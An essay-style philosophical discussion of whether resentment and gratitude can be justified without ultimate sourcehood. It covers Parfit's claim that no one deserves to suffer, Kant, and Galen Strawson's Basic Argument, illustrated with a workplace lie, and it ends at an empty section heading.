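# Ultimate sourcehood and whether resentment and gratitude can be justified

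## The question: what resentment and gratitude suppose about people

Resentment is the anger a person feels towards someone she believes has wronged her. Gratitude is the thankfulness she feels towards someone who has done her good on purpose. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether these feelings make sense if nobody is responsible for the character she acts from. This disagreement is part of the larger debate about free will, and it intensified again after the British philosopher Derek Parfit published *On What Matters* (2011), in which he argued that no one can deserve to suffer but still accepted that people can deserve thanks.

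Suppose Dana and Omar work together, and Dana lies to their manager that Omar has been falsifying his expenses. Omar loses his job as a result. His friend Mei hears what happened and gives up three evenings to help him find another. She goes over his applications and calls people she knows. Omar resents Dana and is grateful to Mei.

Now suppose that genes and upbringing fixed each woman's character. Dana grew up among people who got ahead by running others down, and Mei among people who helped when a neighbour was in trouble. Neither chose her parents or her temperament. Does Omar still have good reason to resent Dana? If he doesn't, does he have good reason to be grateful to Mei, who became kind in much the same way as Dana became spiteful?

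### What the feelings respond to

Philosophers now call such feelings reactive attitudes, a term from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture to the British Academy. Strawson used it for the feelings with which people involved with one another respond to each other's good will, ill will or indifference. Besides resentment and gratitude, which he called "a usefully opposed pair", he listed forgiveness, love and hurt feelings. In his best-known example, someone treads on another person's hand. The pain may be just as sharp whether the person slipped while trying to help or stamped out of malice, but the sufferer will resent the stamp in a way she won't resent the slip.

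The slip and the stamp differ in quality of will, which is the regard, disregard or malice towards others that a person's act expresses. If the quality of will changes, Omar's feelings should change too, even if every consequence stays the same. If Dana had passed on a story she believed, Omar would still have lost his job, but he would have little to resent beyond her carelessness. If Mei had spent those evenings ringing employers for a project of her own, and happened to mention a vacancy that Omar then filled, he would be lucky to know her but would not owe her the kind of thanks he owes her now.

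People also say they are grateful for good weather, so philosophers separate being grateful *that* something happened, which is much the same as being glad of it, from being grateful *to* someone for what she did, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* explains. If Omar ends up in a better job than the one he lost, he may be glad that Dana lied. The philosopher Patrick Fitzgerald comes close to saying that Omar should also be grateful to her. He has argued that the Dalai Lama might owe the Chinese government gratitude for persecuting him, since the persecution gave him the chance to become more virtuous. Tony Manela replies that the Dalai Lama should appreciate the opportunity without being grateful to the people who tried to harm him, which seems the better description of Omar as well. The dispute about free will concerns gratitude to a person. Most philosophers who write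 on the subject think this kind of gratitude requires an intention to benefit, but not success. If Mei's three evenings had come to nothing, she would still deserve Omar's thanks, just as Dana would still deserve his resentment if the manager had not believed her.

Indignation is anger like resentment, but felt on someone else's behalf. Mei, who has lost nothing, is indignant at what Dana did to Omar. Parfit also uses "indignation" for the victim's own anger. Ill will, in his use, is wishing that things go badly for someone. Omar may be angry with Dana and want an apology without hoping that her own career collapses. It is harder to say whether resentment always includes such a wish, and Parfit's position partly depends on the answer.

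People can also see someone in a way that excludes all of these feelings. Strawson noticed that a plea like "she didn't know" removes the ground for resenting this particular act but leaves Dana a person whom others may resent for other things. A plea that "she's only a child", or that she has a severe mental illness, instead invites us to suspend the reactive attitudes towards her. We then take what he called the objective attitude, which means seeing a person as something to manage, treat or understand. If Dana were six years old, Omar would be less inclined to resent her than to talk to her parents. Much of the argument about free will is about whether the facts about genes and upbringing put every adult in the six-year-old's position.

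### Desert and ultimate sourcehood

A person deserves some treatment or response if she is worthy of it because of what she did or is like. Omar could have reasons to blame Dana that don't depend on whether she deserves it. A rebuke might stop her from lying again, or everyone at the firm might have agreed to rules under which liars are rebuked. The philosopher Derk Pereboom defines basic desert to exclude such reasons. On his definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), a person deserves blame in the basic sense "just because she has performed the action", while understanding that it was wrong. The same holds for praise for an admirable act.

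Gregg Caruso and Stephen Morris offer a test of whether someone believes in basic desert. In it, an all-knowing judge hands out rewards and punishments after death, when they can no longer deter, reform or protect anybody. The judge's only possible reason to treat Dana even slightly worse than Mei would be that Dana deserves worse. The test is useful, but it is about reward and punishment, and applying it to Omar's anger takes a further step.

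Caruso and Pereboom, in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, take that step using the notion of accountability. They distinguish several senses of responsibility. Dana's lie is attributable to her because it reflects what she is like. She is answerable for it because Omar can fairly ask her why she did it and whether she thinks it was right. She is accountable for it if it also makes her a proper target of resentment, indignation or punishment. Caruso and Pereboom accept that the lie was Dana's and that she should explain herself. They deny that she is accountable for it, so far as that means she basically deserves those responses.

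Gratitude does not fit easily into this scheme. Wallace (2022), in *A Puzzle Concerning Gratitude and Accountability*, describes accountability as being "on the hook" for what one does, and it is hard to see how Mei is on the hook when Omar is not demanding anything of her. Wallace still counts gratitude as a form of holding someone accountable, because Omar is engaging with Mei as someone who cares about the feelings and attitudes of others.

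Determinism is the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including our acts. This is a stronger supposition than the one about Dana's childhood, which fixed her character but left open whether someone with that character had to lie that day. Determinism is also easy to mistake for fatalism, and Tamler Sommers, a philosopher who denies free will, discusses the difference in *Free Will Skepticism in Action* (2005). Oedipus was fated to kill his father whatever he chose to do. Someone who denies free will can still recognize that Omar's new job depended on Mei's choosing to help, and that he might still be looking if she had stayed at home.

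Compatibilism is the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Most philosophers today hold it, according to Maden's *Compatibilism* (2024). Free will skeptics hold that no one has the kind of freedom that basic desert requires, and usually think this is true whether or not determinism is.

That last clause depends on the idea of ultimate sourcehood. Someone has ultimate sourcehood if she is the origin of her acts in such a way that she is also responsible for the character and motives that produced them. The philosopher Bruce Waller, who thinks nobody has it, speaks of "the godlike power of making ourselves from scratch". Galen Strawson, who is P. F. Strawson's son and his opponent on this subject, told Sommers in *An Interview with Galen Strawson* that the corresponding kind of responsibility is being "absolutely, radically, buck-stoppingly responsible".

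Some philosophers use "ultimate source" for something less demanding than full ultimate sourcehood. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), an agent is the ultimate source of an act only if something necessary for the act originates with her, so that conditions in place before she was born did not already guarantee it. Suppose that until the last second nothing had settled whether Dana would speak to the manager. She may then meet this weaker condition. But she was still deciding under the influence of an envy she never picked, so she is no closer to being responsible for the character that shaped her decision. This is why the argument of a skeptic who has full ultimate sourcehood in mind does not depend on whether physics supports determinism.

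### The skeptical argument

With these terms the doubt about Omar's feelings becomes an argument in four steps, with "deserve" meaning basic desert throughout:

1. Resentment and gratitude are justified only if the people they are directed at deserve them.
2. A person deserves resentment or gratitude only if she is the ultimate source of what she did.
3. No one is the ultimate source of what she does.
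4. So neither resentment nor gratitude is ever justified.

The reasoning is valid. If no one is an ultimate source, no one deserves either response, and if desert is necessary for justification, neither response is ever justified. Anyone who thinks Omar's feelings are justified has to reject a premise, at least for one of the two attitudes.

This argument goes further than Parfit did. In a passage of *On What Matters*, reproduced in *In Memoriam*, a notice of his death on the blog The Secular Frontier, he wrote that we can deserve "gratitude, praise, and the kind of blame that is merely moral dispraise". He thought no one could deserve to suffer or to be less happy, because that would require being responsible for how we are. On his view, when people treat us wrongly we can justifiably be indignant, but we cannot justifiably bear them ill will or even stop wishing them well. So Omar may be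 angry with Dana. He may want her to grasp what she did, though grasping it will make her feel terrible, and he may stop liking her and avoid her. But he cannot justifiably hope that her life goes badly. Nothing changes in how he may feel towards Mei. Parfit accepted that no one is an ultimate source, and he accepted a version of step 2 about deserving to suffer, but he did not extend it to gratitude.

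Nayfeld (2019), in *Faut-il mériter de souffrir pour être puni ?*, thinks that if determinism rules out deserving to suffer, it also rules out every other kind of desert that Parfit wanted to keep. On that view, Parfit was committed to roughly the four-step argument. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell had raised a related worry in *Cosmic Injustice is Bad, Mmkay?* (2010), a post on his blog Philosophy, et cetera. He asked whether extending Parfit's skepticism to the positive attitudes would mean that gratitude is never warranted either. Chappell found that unappealing and took it as a further reason to doubt the skepticism.

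### Who rejects which step

A few philosophers accept that desert requires ultimate sourcehood and think that people have it, so they reject step 3. Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, lists some of them. Kant held that a human being must make himself into whatever he is to become morally, since otherwise he could be neither good nor evil. Jean-Paul Sartre spoke of the choice each man makes of his personality, and the historian E. H. Carr thought normal adults morally responsible for theirs. The thirteenth-century friar Peter John Olivi argued from our ordinary attitudes. Coren (2019), in *Freedom, Gratitude, and Resentment*, reports that Olivi thought these attitudes make it obvious that we have free will, and that they would be senseless if we did not firmly believe in it. For someone who reasons this way, the absurdity of giving up resentment and gratitude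 is evidence that the skeptic has made a mistake.

Skeptics disagree about why step 3 is true. Galen Strawson thinks ultimate sourcehood is impossible in any kind of universe. Pereboom allows that a person might have the control that basic desert requires if she caused her own decisions and nothing caused her to cause them, but he thinks our best physical theories rule out such people.

Most compatibilists object to step 2. They have only rarely tried to show that someone in a deterministic world could be the ultimate source of her acts. They usually reply that freedom never required this, and that it is enough that Dana knew what she was doing, could weigh reasons and acted on her own motives. Chappell also rejects the demand for ultimate sourcehood, but because he finds it much less plausible than the concrete judgments it would overturn. He also thinks that how someone became vicious has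 no bearing on whether it is bad for her to flourish. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, points out that common sense both supports and contradicts the demand for self-creation. This is a problem for the skeptic in particular, who needs people to find the demand obvious.

P. F. Strawson disputes step 1 because he held that the reactive attitudes as a whole need no justification from outside. Daniel Dennett and Manuel Vargas have reason to resist it because they think the practice of treating people as deserving blame is worth keeping for its good effects. If so, Omar's resentment could be justified even if Dana doesn't deserve it in the basic sense.

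Step 1 is also less secure for gratitude than for resentment. We can be thankful to a small child for a kindness without supposing she is praiseworthy in the basic sense, and Pereboom relies on this when he argues that thankfulness, and joy at what others do for us, would survive the loss of basic desert. He is prepared to give up resentment in favour of disappointment, sorrow and resolve. Sommers would cheerfully give it up too, and he advises treating scheming colleagues with the objective attitude and a sense of humour. He would have to give Omar more or less the same advice about Dana.

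## Parfit's argument that no one can deserve to suffer

Parfit set out the argument in "Free Will and Desert", chapter 11 of the first volume of *On What Matters*. He had long believed its conclusion. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995) he gave free will as the most straightforward example of a metaphysical question whose answer should affect what we care about. But he added the chapter late. A Kantian blogger points out in *Parfit and Kant on Free Will* (2012) that the corresponding parts of the lectures and early draft behind the book don't discuss the topic.

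The chapter matters to the book's main project of showing that the best versions of Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist ethics agree. Kant thought that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, while consequentialists have usually thought all suffering bad, so the theories could hardly agree if some people did deserve to suffer. In *Parfit on Free Will, Desert, and the Fairness of Punishment*, Smilansky (2016) even says that the project depends on rejecting desert.

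Parfit spends most of the chapter arguing with Kant, who thought that acting wrongly and deserving to suffer both require a freedom that no event in the natural world could have. Parfit agreed that deserving to suffer requires this freedom, but not that acting wrongly does. He thought that no one has this freedom, so no one can deserve to suffer.

### From wrongness to a freedom outside time

In the world as it appears to us, Kant held, earlier conditions cause every event, including everything people do. Pereboom (2026), in *Kant on Free Will*, treats this as the starting point of Kant's problem. Someone who knew everything about us could predict our behaviour as surely as the path of a star. Yet Kant was also certain that people act wrongly. Nayfeld reports the seven steps in which Parfit reconstructs Kant's way from there to a freedom outside nature. Applied to Dana's lie about Omar, they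 are:

1. Dana's lie was wrong only if she ought to have acted differently.
2. She ought to have acted differently only if she could have.
3. So her lie was wrong only if she could have acted differently.
4. If her lie was merely an event in space and time, earlier events made it inevitable, and she could not have acted differently.
5. So if her lie was merely an event in space and time, it was not wrong.
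6. But it was wrong.
7. So it was not merely an event in space and time.

The second step is the principle that "ought" implies "can". If a man drowns in a river in Peru, someone in Norway hasn't acted wrongly by failing to pull him out.

To make room for the conclusion, Kant distinguished Dana as she appears, who lives in time and could not have kept quiet, from Dana as she is in herself, who stands outside time and acts spontaneously. He thought that even people who seem to be born criminals are as responsible as anyone else, though it looks unfair to blame people for a character they never chose, because their crimes come from bad principles they freely adopted. In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone*, a late work that *The Search for the Self* discusses, Kant claims that each of us freely chooses our most fundamental moral character.

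Parfit objects to the sixth step by asking how anyone can know that Dana acted wrongly, and that morality isn't an illusion, before knowing whether her act was the kind of thing that can be wrong. Kant might answer that awareness of the moral law is a "fact of reason" and needs no other support. In the Cogito interview Parfit considered a similar argument, which starts from the premise that we deserve punishment for our crimes and concludes that determinism is false. He thought it useless, since it's hard to see how we could be sure of the premise without already being sure about determinism. It would help to know that God treats us as deserving punishment and is never unjust, but then the argument would depend on a belief about God. If Parfit is right, Olivi wasn't justified in inferring free will from resentment and gratitude either.

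This may be too strict. Many people are surer that Dana was wrong to lie than they are of anything in physics, and it isn't obvious that they must suspend that judgment until physicists have finished their work. But Parfit doesn't need this objection, because he also rejects the fourth step.

### What "could have done otherwise" means

Suppose Omar tells Dana that she could have kept quiet. He might mean that she could have done so even if everything up to that moment had been exactly the same. Parfit calls this the categorical sense. He thinks that if we meant this, we should stop saying such things, because he accepts that the same causes produce the same effects. But Omar might only mean that Dana would have kept quiet if she had chosen to, which Parfit calls the hypothetical sense. Determinism doesn't rule this out, and Dana could have kept quiet in this sense, since nothing was wrong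 with her self-control and nobody was threatening her. Parfit thinks an act can be wrong as long as the person could have acted differently in the hypothetical sense.

Nayfeld finds versions of this idea in Hobbes, Locke and Hume, and the philosopher G. E. Moore used it to explain why we treat a criminal differently from someone who has caught a disease. The criminal would have refrained if he had wanted to, but the patient would have fallen ill whatever he wanted.

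According to Parfit, Kant missed this because he confused determinism with fatalism. Only fatalism would make it pointless for Dana to think about what to do, because it implies that Omar would have lost his job whatever she chose. Under determinism, if she had stopped to think about Omar, her thinking would have been one of the causes of what happened. Some philosophers have held that nobody can believe in determinism while making a decision, but Parfit told Cogito that he felt no tension between the two.

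Kant knew the hypothetical reply and called it a "wretched subterfuge". The Kantian blogger agrees, and thinks Parfit has answered the wrong question. According to *Parfit and Kant on Free Will*, Kant's question is whether an action originates outside the agent or in something spontaneous within her, and facts about what would have happened under other conditions are irrelevant to that. This is a fair description of the freedom Kant wanted. But Parfit claims only that Dana can have acted wrongly without it, and the blogger gives no separate reason to think that she can't.

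Two twentieth-century philosophers raised more serious objections to Moore's version of the analysis. J. L. Austin imagined a golfer who misses a short putt and says that he could have holed it. In Nayfeld's retelling, the golfer is a national champion who almost never misses from there and was concentrating as hard as he could. He did try, so it isn't true that he would have holed it if he had chosen or tried to. But he may well have been able to hole it. So a person can have the ability even when the hypothetical statement is false.

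Roderick Chisholm argued that it can be true that a person would have acted otherwise if he had wanted to, even though he couldn't have acted otherwise. In Nayfeld's adaptation of his example, a secret agent drugs a soldier without his knowledge, and the soldier shoots a general. If the soldier had wanted not to shoot, he wouldn't have. But under the drug he couldn't have wanted that, so it seems false that he could have held his fire. We might add the requirement that he could have wanted something else, but that requirement also contains "could", so it needs the same analysis and the same addition, without end.

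Austin's golfer is a weak objection to Parfit, who needs only that the hypothetical ability is enough for wrongness. The example shows at most that people sometimes have abilities which the analysis overlooks. The soldier is a stronger objection, because he has the hypothetical ability and we still don't think he acted wrongly. Parfit could reply that wrongness also requires the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them. The drug took this capacity from the soldier, and small children and people with severe mental illnesses may also lack it, but Dana had it. An opponent will ask why Dana's envy, which she didn't choose, is any different from the drug. Nayfeld concludes that determinism may be compatible with the freedom that punishment presupposes, but that neither Moore nor Parfit has shown that it is.

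If the hypothetical "could" isn't enough, we lose much more than desert. Determinism would mean that no one is ever able to act differently, so no one ever ought to have acted differently. Dana's lie would then not have been wrong, and Omar would have no wrong to be indignant about.

Some skeptics have looked for something that would survive even then. In *Hard Determinism, Humeanism, and Virtue Ethics*, Vilhauer (2008) argues that hard determinists, who believe that determinism is true and rules out free will, can still explain how we have moral reasons to do things we don't do. A person may act viciously on her strongest desire and yet have most reason, all things considered, to act virtuously. Dana would then have had most reason to keep quiet, whether or not she could have. Pereboom also keeps the judgment that some acts are morally bad. Omar can therefore complain that Dana did something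 bad to him that she had good reason not to do. But that is a weaker complaint than that she ought not to have done it, and Parfit allowed indignation specifically towards people who treat us wrongly. Parfit therefore needs obligation to survive, which requires the hypothetical "could" or some improvement on it.

### Why deserving to suffer requires more

Kant described a man who enjoys tormenting peaceful people and finally gets a sound beating. Kant thought everyone would approve of the beating and consider it good in itself, even if nothing further came of it. He also thought the man himself would have to admit that he deserved it. Parfit denies this kind of desert, which goes well beyond the idea that a beating might teach the man a lesson.

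Kant also believed that if our acts were merely events in time, no one could deserve to suffer for them. Here Parfit agrees. In a passage that the quotation blog philosophybits reproduces, he calls Kant's view "a profound truth", and says that we can be morally responsible, but never in any way that could make us deserve to suffer. Since Parfit thinks our acts *are* merely events in time, he draws the conclusion that Kant avoided:

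1. To deserve to suffer for what we do, we must be responsible for being how we are.
2. Our acts, including the choices that shaped our characters, are merely events in time.
3. Earlier events either fully cause such acts or leave them partly random.
4. In neither case are we responsible for being how we are.
5. So no one can deserve to suffer.

Parfit's first premise, in the wording Chappell quotes on Philosophy, et cetera, is that we must be responsible for being "in the relevant ways" how we are. Dana's height and accent aren't relevant, so she needn't have chosen them. Her lie came from envy and from indifference to what happened to Omar, so on Parfit's view she can deserve to suffer for it only if she is responsible for having been envious and indifferent.

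The third premise addresses the hope that determinism is false. Suppose that at fifteen Dana was equally inclined to repeat a cruel rumour and to drop it, and that a random event in her brain tipped her towards repeating it. She enjoyed the attention, did it again, and grew into the person who lied about Omar. Without the random event she would have become kinder. She is no more responsible for her character than if an uncle had taught her to spread rumours. In the Cogito interview Parfit agreed with those who think there would be no basis for desert even if determinism were false.

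In *Parfit and Kant on Free Will*, the Kantian blogger denies that an act must be either caused or random. The blogger argues that if we ask why Dana lied, and then why she cared more about promotion than about Omar, we eventually reach a basic principle that she treats as sufficient, and that an act resting on such a principle isn't random. That seems right about the act, but it doesn't explain why Dana has that principle when Mei has a different one. If earlier events explain it, Dana isn't responsible for it in the sense Parfit has in mind, and if nothing explains it, it's hard to see how she could be. Kant's answer was that she adopted it freely, which brings back the choice outside time.

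Such a choice would satisfy Parfit's first premise, but Parfit thinks the idea unintelligible. That is plausible even without a detailed theory of time, because people choose after a period in which they haven't yet chosen, and a Dana outside time has no such period. It's also unclear what she would base the choice on if she has no character until she makes it. Galen Strawson raises this kind of difficulty against every form of self-creation. And nothing explains why the choice would cover her spite but not, say, a mental illness. Parfit wrote, in a sentence Nayfeld quotes, that the badness of being a cruel murderer is "relevantly similar" to the badness of being insane, and hardly anyone thinks that the insane chose their condition.

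Kant's defender replies that Kant claimed only that no one can prove timeless freedom impossible, and never promised a theory of it. This might be enough to let someone go on hoping that he is free, but it's a poor basis for thinking it good that another person suffers.

Schopenhauer tried to keep Kant's picture in a different form. As Janaway explains in *Necessity, Responsibility and Character*, Schopenhauer held that our actions follow necessarily from our characters and only reveal them, and that our real responsibility is for what we are. Parfit thinks we can't be responsible for what we are. A defender of desert could accept that Dana is responsible for what she is even though she didn't make herself that way, but this would mean giving up the requirement of self-creation, and with it Parfit's first premise.

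The first premise is therefore the one that needs support. Nayfeld asks why desert, a moral notion, should require a different freedom from the one morality requires. If the hypothetical "could" is enough for Dana's act to be wrong, it might also be enough for her to deserve punishment, since she had a choice and knew what she was doing.

A defender of Parfit could distinguish two kinds of responsibility. Dana has the first kind if she could recognise the reasons against lying and act on them, and it makes her act wrong and opens her to criticism. The second kind would make it good, or at least not bad, that she suffers. If responsibility simply meant deserving punishment, she couldn't have the first without the second. But calling her act wrong takes nothing away from her, while saying that she deserves to suffer means that her pain no longer counts against what happens to her. It's at least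 reasonable to require more than the first kind of responsibility before saying that she deserves to suffer.

This doesn't prove that the extra requirement is responsibility for one's own character, and Parfit didn't claim to have a proof. He wrote that he believed "very strongly" that no one could ever deserve to suffer, and according to The New York Review of Books, he saw this as an objective truth. But he accepted that some people disagree, and thought there might be an undiscovered argument that would convince them.

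### What people can deserve, and how we may feel about wrongdoers

Parfit thought that people can deserve gratitude, praise and moral dispraise, as well as strong criticism for acting irrationally, and he was willing to call some irrational people stupid or crazy. But he thought that no one can deserve to suffer, to be less happy or, as Nayfeld reports, to be punished.

In the passage on The Secular Frontier, Parfit draws the same line between the attitudes he allows and those he forbids. Omar may be indignant, stop liking Dana and avoid her in morally acceptable ways, but he may not wish her ill or stop wishing her well.

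Dislike fits easily into Parfit's view because it doesn't depend on responsibility. Omar can dislike Dana's company for the same sort of reason that he might dislike a bore's. The ban on withdrawing good will is more surprising, since people who have just lost their jobs because of a lie don't usually feel obliged to hope that the liar does well. But it follows from the claim that no one can deserve to be less happy. If Dana's lie doesn't make her happiness matter less, it gives Omar no reason to care less whether she is happy. Parfit made the same point about criminals in the Cogito interview, saying that people who give up desert won't think a criminal's suffering matters less than an innocent person's.

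Parfit was harder on anger in that interview than in *On What Matters*. He said he often got angry with material objects and sometimes wanted to kick his car. Because this was obviously irrational, he found it easier to think that his anger with people was irrational too. In the book, he holds that we can justifiably be indignant when people treat us wrongly. So the indignation he defends has to be more than his anger at the car. It has to respond to the fact that Dana acted wrongly, without including a wish that she suffer.

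Nayfeld doubts that the two lists are compatible. Blame and harsh criticism hurt, and he thinks it would be strange to tell Dana that she deserves them but doesn't deserve to suffer, while knowing that they will make her suffer. But we do make this distinction elsewhere. A student who hands in a bad essay deserves a bad mark. His teacher may know that the mark will make him miserable for a week without thinking that he deserves to be miserable, and she would be glad if he took it calmly. Parfit can say the same about Dana, provided that the blame would be just as appropriate if it didn't hurt.

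### Suffering that no one deserves

Parfit also held that undeserved suffering is necessarily bad in itself. One of his examples is a fawn that dies trapped in a forest fire. Nayfeld considers this view incoherent. The word "undeserved" seems to make sense only if some suffering could be deserved. Many determinists have concluded that in a wholly determined world suffering is neither deserved nor undeserved, and is just something that had to happen. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a determinist could keep the word "desert" only by redefining it, so that someone deserves a reward if it's useful to reward her. In that sense people can deserve to suffer, because suffering is often useful.

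The objection seems weaker than it looks, at least as a point about the word "undeserved". We can say that everyone hanged at Salem was innocent of witchcraft without supposing that anyone could have been guilty of it. In the same way, "undeserved" can mean "not deserved", and then all suffering is undeserved if no one can deserve to suffer. Parfit's example of the fawn suggests that he used the word this way, since a fawn can't deserve anything by acting well or badly.

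Nayfeld has a better point about happiness. Parfit partly accepted Kant's idea that the highest good would be a world in which everyone is virtuous and happy, and he thought we should try to help people who are less happy than they deserve. If some people are less happy than they deserve, it seems that others could be happier than they deserve, and these people would deserve to be less happy than they are.

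This follows only if desert sets an exact amount. It might instead set a minimum, as a minimum wage does. An employer who pays less than the minimum wrongs his workers, but a worker who earns more isn't overpaid. Mei could then deserve to be happier than she is, even though no one deserves to be less happy. But it's still puzzling why Mei's minimum should be higher than Dana's if neither is responsible for how she is. And if their minimums are the same, it's no longer clear that virtue affects what they deserve.

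### Punishment after fair warning

If no one can deserve punishment, Parfit has to explain whether we may still send people to prison. His answer is the Fair Warning View, in Appendix E of the second volume.

Parfit opposes retributivism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* describes with three principles: that people who commit certain wrongs deserve to suffer a proportionate punishment, that it's good in itself if a legitimate punisher gives it to them, and that it's wrong to intentionally punish the innocent or to punish anyone too severely. He rejects the first two. He wants to keep most of the protection that the third gives to innocent people, but he can't justify it by saying that the guilty deserve punishment and the innocent don't.

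So Parfit relies on fairness, which he thinks is different from desert. Nayfeld illustrates the difference with a Nazi criminal convicted under a law that came into force only after his crimes. Some retributivists would say that he deserves his punishment even though it's unfair. A football team that plays cynically but scores the most goals wins fairly, though it may not deserve to win. We judge desert by what people did or are like, and fairness by whether the rules existed in advance and applied to everyone. Punishing someone who has broken no law is unfair in this sense, and Parfit thinks it's almost always wrong.

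A fair penalty must also deter enough crime to be worth the suffering it causes. Even then, Parfit thinks we should deeply regret imposing it. Criminals have often had worse lives than their victims. He asks us to see prisoners as we see people in quarantine, who lose their freedom because they carry a dangerous disease, and whose well-being matters as much as ours.

Nayfeld objects that quarantine isn't punishment, because a judge who means to deter wants the sentence to be unpleasant, while a doctor who isolates a patient doesn't want the isolation to be. He also worries that treating criminals like the sick equates them with people who can't reason, which is the complaint C. S. Lewis made against humanitarian theories of punishment. He adds that there is no clear, uncontroversial evidence that punishment deters. Parfit could accept this last point without changing his view, since a penalty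 that doesn't deter fails his own test. The quarantine objection is harder for him to answer, because deterrence works through the unpleasantness of the penalty, so he can't treat that as a side effect.

Smilansky argues that if we take the problem of free will seriously, we can't consistently believe both that no one deserves punishment and that penalties are fair. The dispute is about whether a warning makes a penalty fair to someone who ignores it. Parfit can reply that, unlike a patient in quarantine, a thief knew the penalty and would have avoided it if he had chosen to. That gives us some reason to make him bear the burden of preventing theft rather than someone picked at random. But this again shows only that he could have acted differently in the hypothetical sense. The thief's character led him to ignore a warning that other people heed, and Parfit has already said that the thief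 isn't responsible for that character in the way that deserving to suffer would require.

Smilansky argued earlier, in *Hard Determinism and Punishment*, that people who deny desert may lock up dangerous offenders but must compensate them for a hardship nobody deserves by making life inside as pleasant as possible. He calls this "funishment". It would cost a great deal and deter hardly anyone, so he regards it as a reason to reject the denial of desert.

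Parfit can avoid funishment only if it's fair to let prisoners suffer for the sake of deterrence. This is fair on his narrow notion of fairness, which concerns whether people knew the rules and could have followed them by choosing to. But if fairness also concerns who ends up suffering because of a character they never chose, Parfit would have to say that penalties are justified though partly unfair to the people who undergo them. His call for regret fits this second view better.

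## Arguments that desert requires ultimate sourcehood

Parfit's argument depends on the premise that Dana can deserve to suffer for her lie only if she is responsible for having been envious and indifferent. He largely took this for granted, but other philosophers have argued for it or for something close to it. Galen Strawson thinks the premise follows from the fact that people act as they do because of how they are. Pereboom starts from cases in which neuroscientists manipulate a man into committing murder, and reaches a weaker requirement than Parfit's. Robert Kane accepts that desert requires us to have helped make ourselves who we are, but thinks we sometimes have.

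### The Basic Argument

Galen Strawson calls his argument the Basic Argument and claims no originality for it. Nietzsche had already mocked the wish to be the cause of oneself, comparing it to Baron Munchausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The argument concerns what Strawson calls true moral responsibility, which he explains with the story of heaven and hell. If people have this kind of responsibility, it at least makes sense to suppose that eternal torment could be a just punishment for some of them and eternal bliss a just reward for others. One can understand the idea without believing the story, and many atheists have thought that they were responsible in this way.

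With Dana in it, the argument runs as follows:

1. Dana lied because of the way she was.
2. So to be truly responsible for lying, she must be truly responsible for the way she was, at least in certain crucial mental respects.
3. To be truly responsible for the way she was, she must have intentionally made herself that way.
4. She could do this only if she already had an earlier nature, in the light of which she chose what to become.
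5. To be truly responsible for the result, she must be truly responsible for that earlier nature too.
6. So she must have intentionally given herself the earlier nature, in the light of a still earlier one, and so on without end.
7. No one can complete an endless series of choices, so Dana is not truly responsible for lying.

The argument applies to acts that people perform for a reason, not to reflexes. Dana spoke to the manager because she wanted to get ahead and didn't much care what happened to Omar. Someone with different wants would have kept quiet in the same office with the same opportunity.

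Suppose Dana did make herself ruthless. At nineteen she lost a scholarship to a rival who had flattered the examiners, and she decided never to let scruples hold her back again. She practised, and by thirty ruthlessness came naturally to her. Even in this case, which looks like the strongest one for holding her responsible for her character, she made the decision because she already cared more about winning than about being decent. Another girl who lost the same scholarship might have shrugged, or resolved to be fairer than the examiners. Perhaps Dana had also chosen to care about winning, by deciding at fourteen to model herself on a successful aunt, but then she already admired the aunt. Each earlier choice we add is explained by preferences she already had, and we soon reach a child too young to choose her values at all.

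Strawson grants that people can change themselves. Dana might see what she has become, go to a therapist and end up kinder than Mei. But whether she wants to change, and how well she succeeds, will depend on what she is like when she starts. Causing her own envy by accident, for instance by reading for years about people luckier than herself, would not make her responsible either, because Strawson requires that she consciously chose to be a certain way and succeeded in becoming it.

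He regards it as beyond dispute that we do what we do because of the way we are. He expects opponents to resist the next step, that to be responsible for what we do we must be responsible for the way we are. The reasoning is that if Dana is responsible for nothing about herself, it's hard to see how she could be responsible for what she does as a result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the argument don't require a person to be responsible for every factor that contributes to her act, so Dana needn't be responsible for the manager's gullibility. They require only that at least one contributing factor be up to her, which is enough to start the regress. Most compatibilists reject even this weaker requirement.

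No step of the Basic Argument involves determinism. Parfit needed a premise about whether earlier events fully cause our acts or leave them partly random. Strawson discusses randomness only in reply to someone who hopes it could make us ultimately responsible, and he replies much as Parfit does. The regress may stop at a random event in Dana's brain, but she didn't choose that event.

One way to resist this argument is to separate Dana's self from her character. On this picture her envy and ambition incline her towards lying, but she stands apart from them, considers these inclinations, and decides. Many people experience difficult choices this way. Strawson replies that, unless chance plays a part, the self must also decide as it does because of the way it is. If Dana's self gives in to envy and Mei's doesn't, either something about the two selves explains the difference or nothing does.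 If something does, we have to ask whether Dana is responsible for having that sort of self, and the regress starts again.

If the argument is sound, no one could be truly responsible in any possible universe, and no discovery in physics or neuroscience could change this. Strawson says that it is exactly as just to punish or reward people for their actions as for the natural colour of their hair. But the lie would still be Dana's, it would still be wrong, and she would still have kept quiet if she had chosen to. Strawson grants that she has the kind of responsibility that compatibilists describe, and denies only that this could make punishing her ultimately just.

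Someone might accept this about hell and still think that Omar's cold stare requires much less of Dana. But the regress doesn't depend on how severe the response is. If Dana isn't the ultimate source of her lie, that's true whether she faces hell or a stare. Severity matters when we ask whether she has to be the ultimate source to deserve the response, and it's easier to believe that she must be when the penalty is eternal torment.

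Strawson reports that the argument convinces almost all his students, and that only two rejected it in fifteen years. This is some evidence that the requirement is natural, though the students had learned the argument from a persuasive believer in it. The conclusion is also hard to keep believing. Strawson imagines someone about to spend her last ten pounds on a cake, who meets a person collecting for Oxfam on the steps of the shop. She will feel that the choice is entirely up to her, even if she accepts the Basic Argument. In *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, an interview with Sommers, Strawson says that the impossibility of ultimate responsibility can be proved with complete certainty, but that he can't really accept it himself.

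### Self-forming choices and luck

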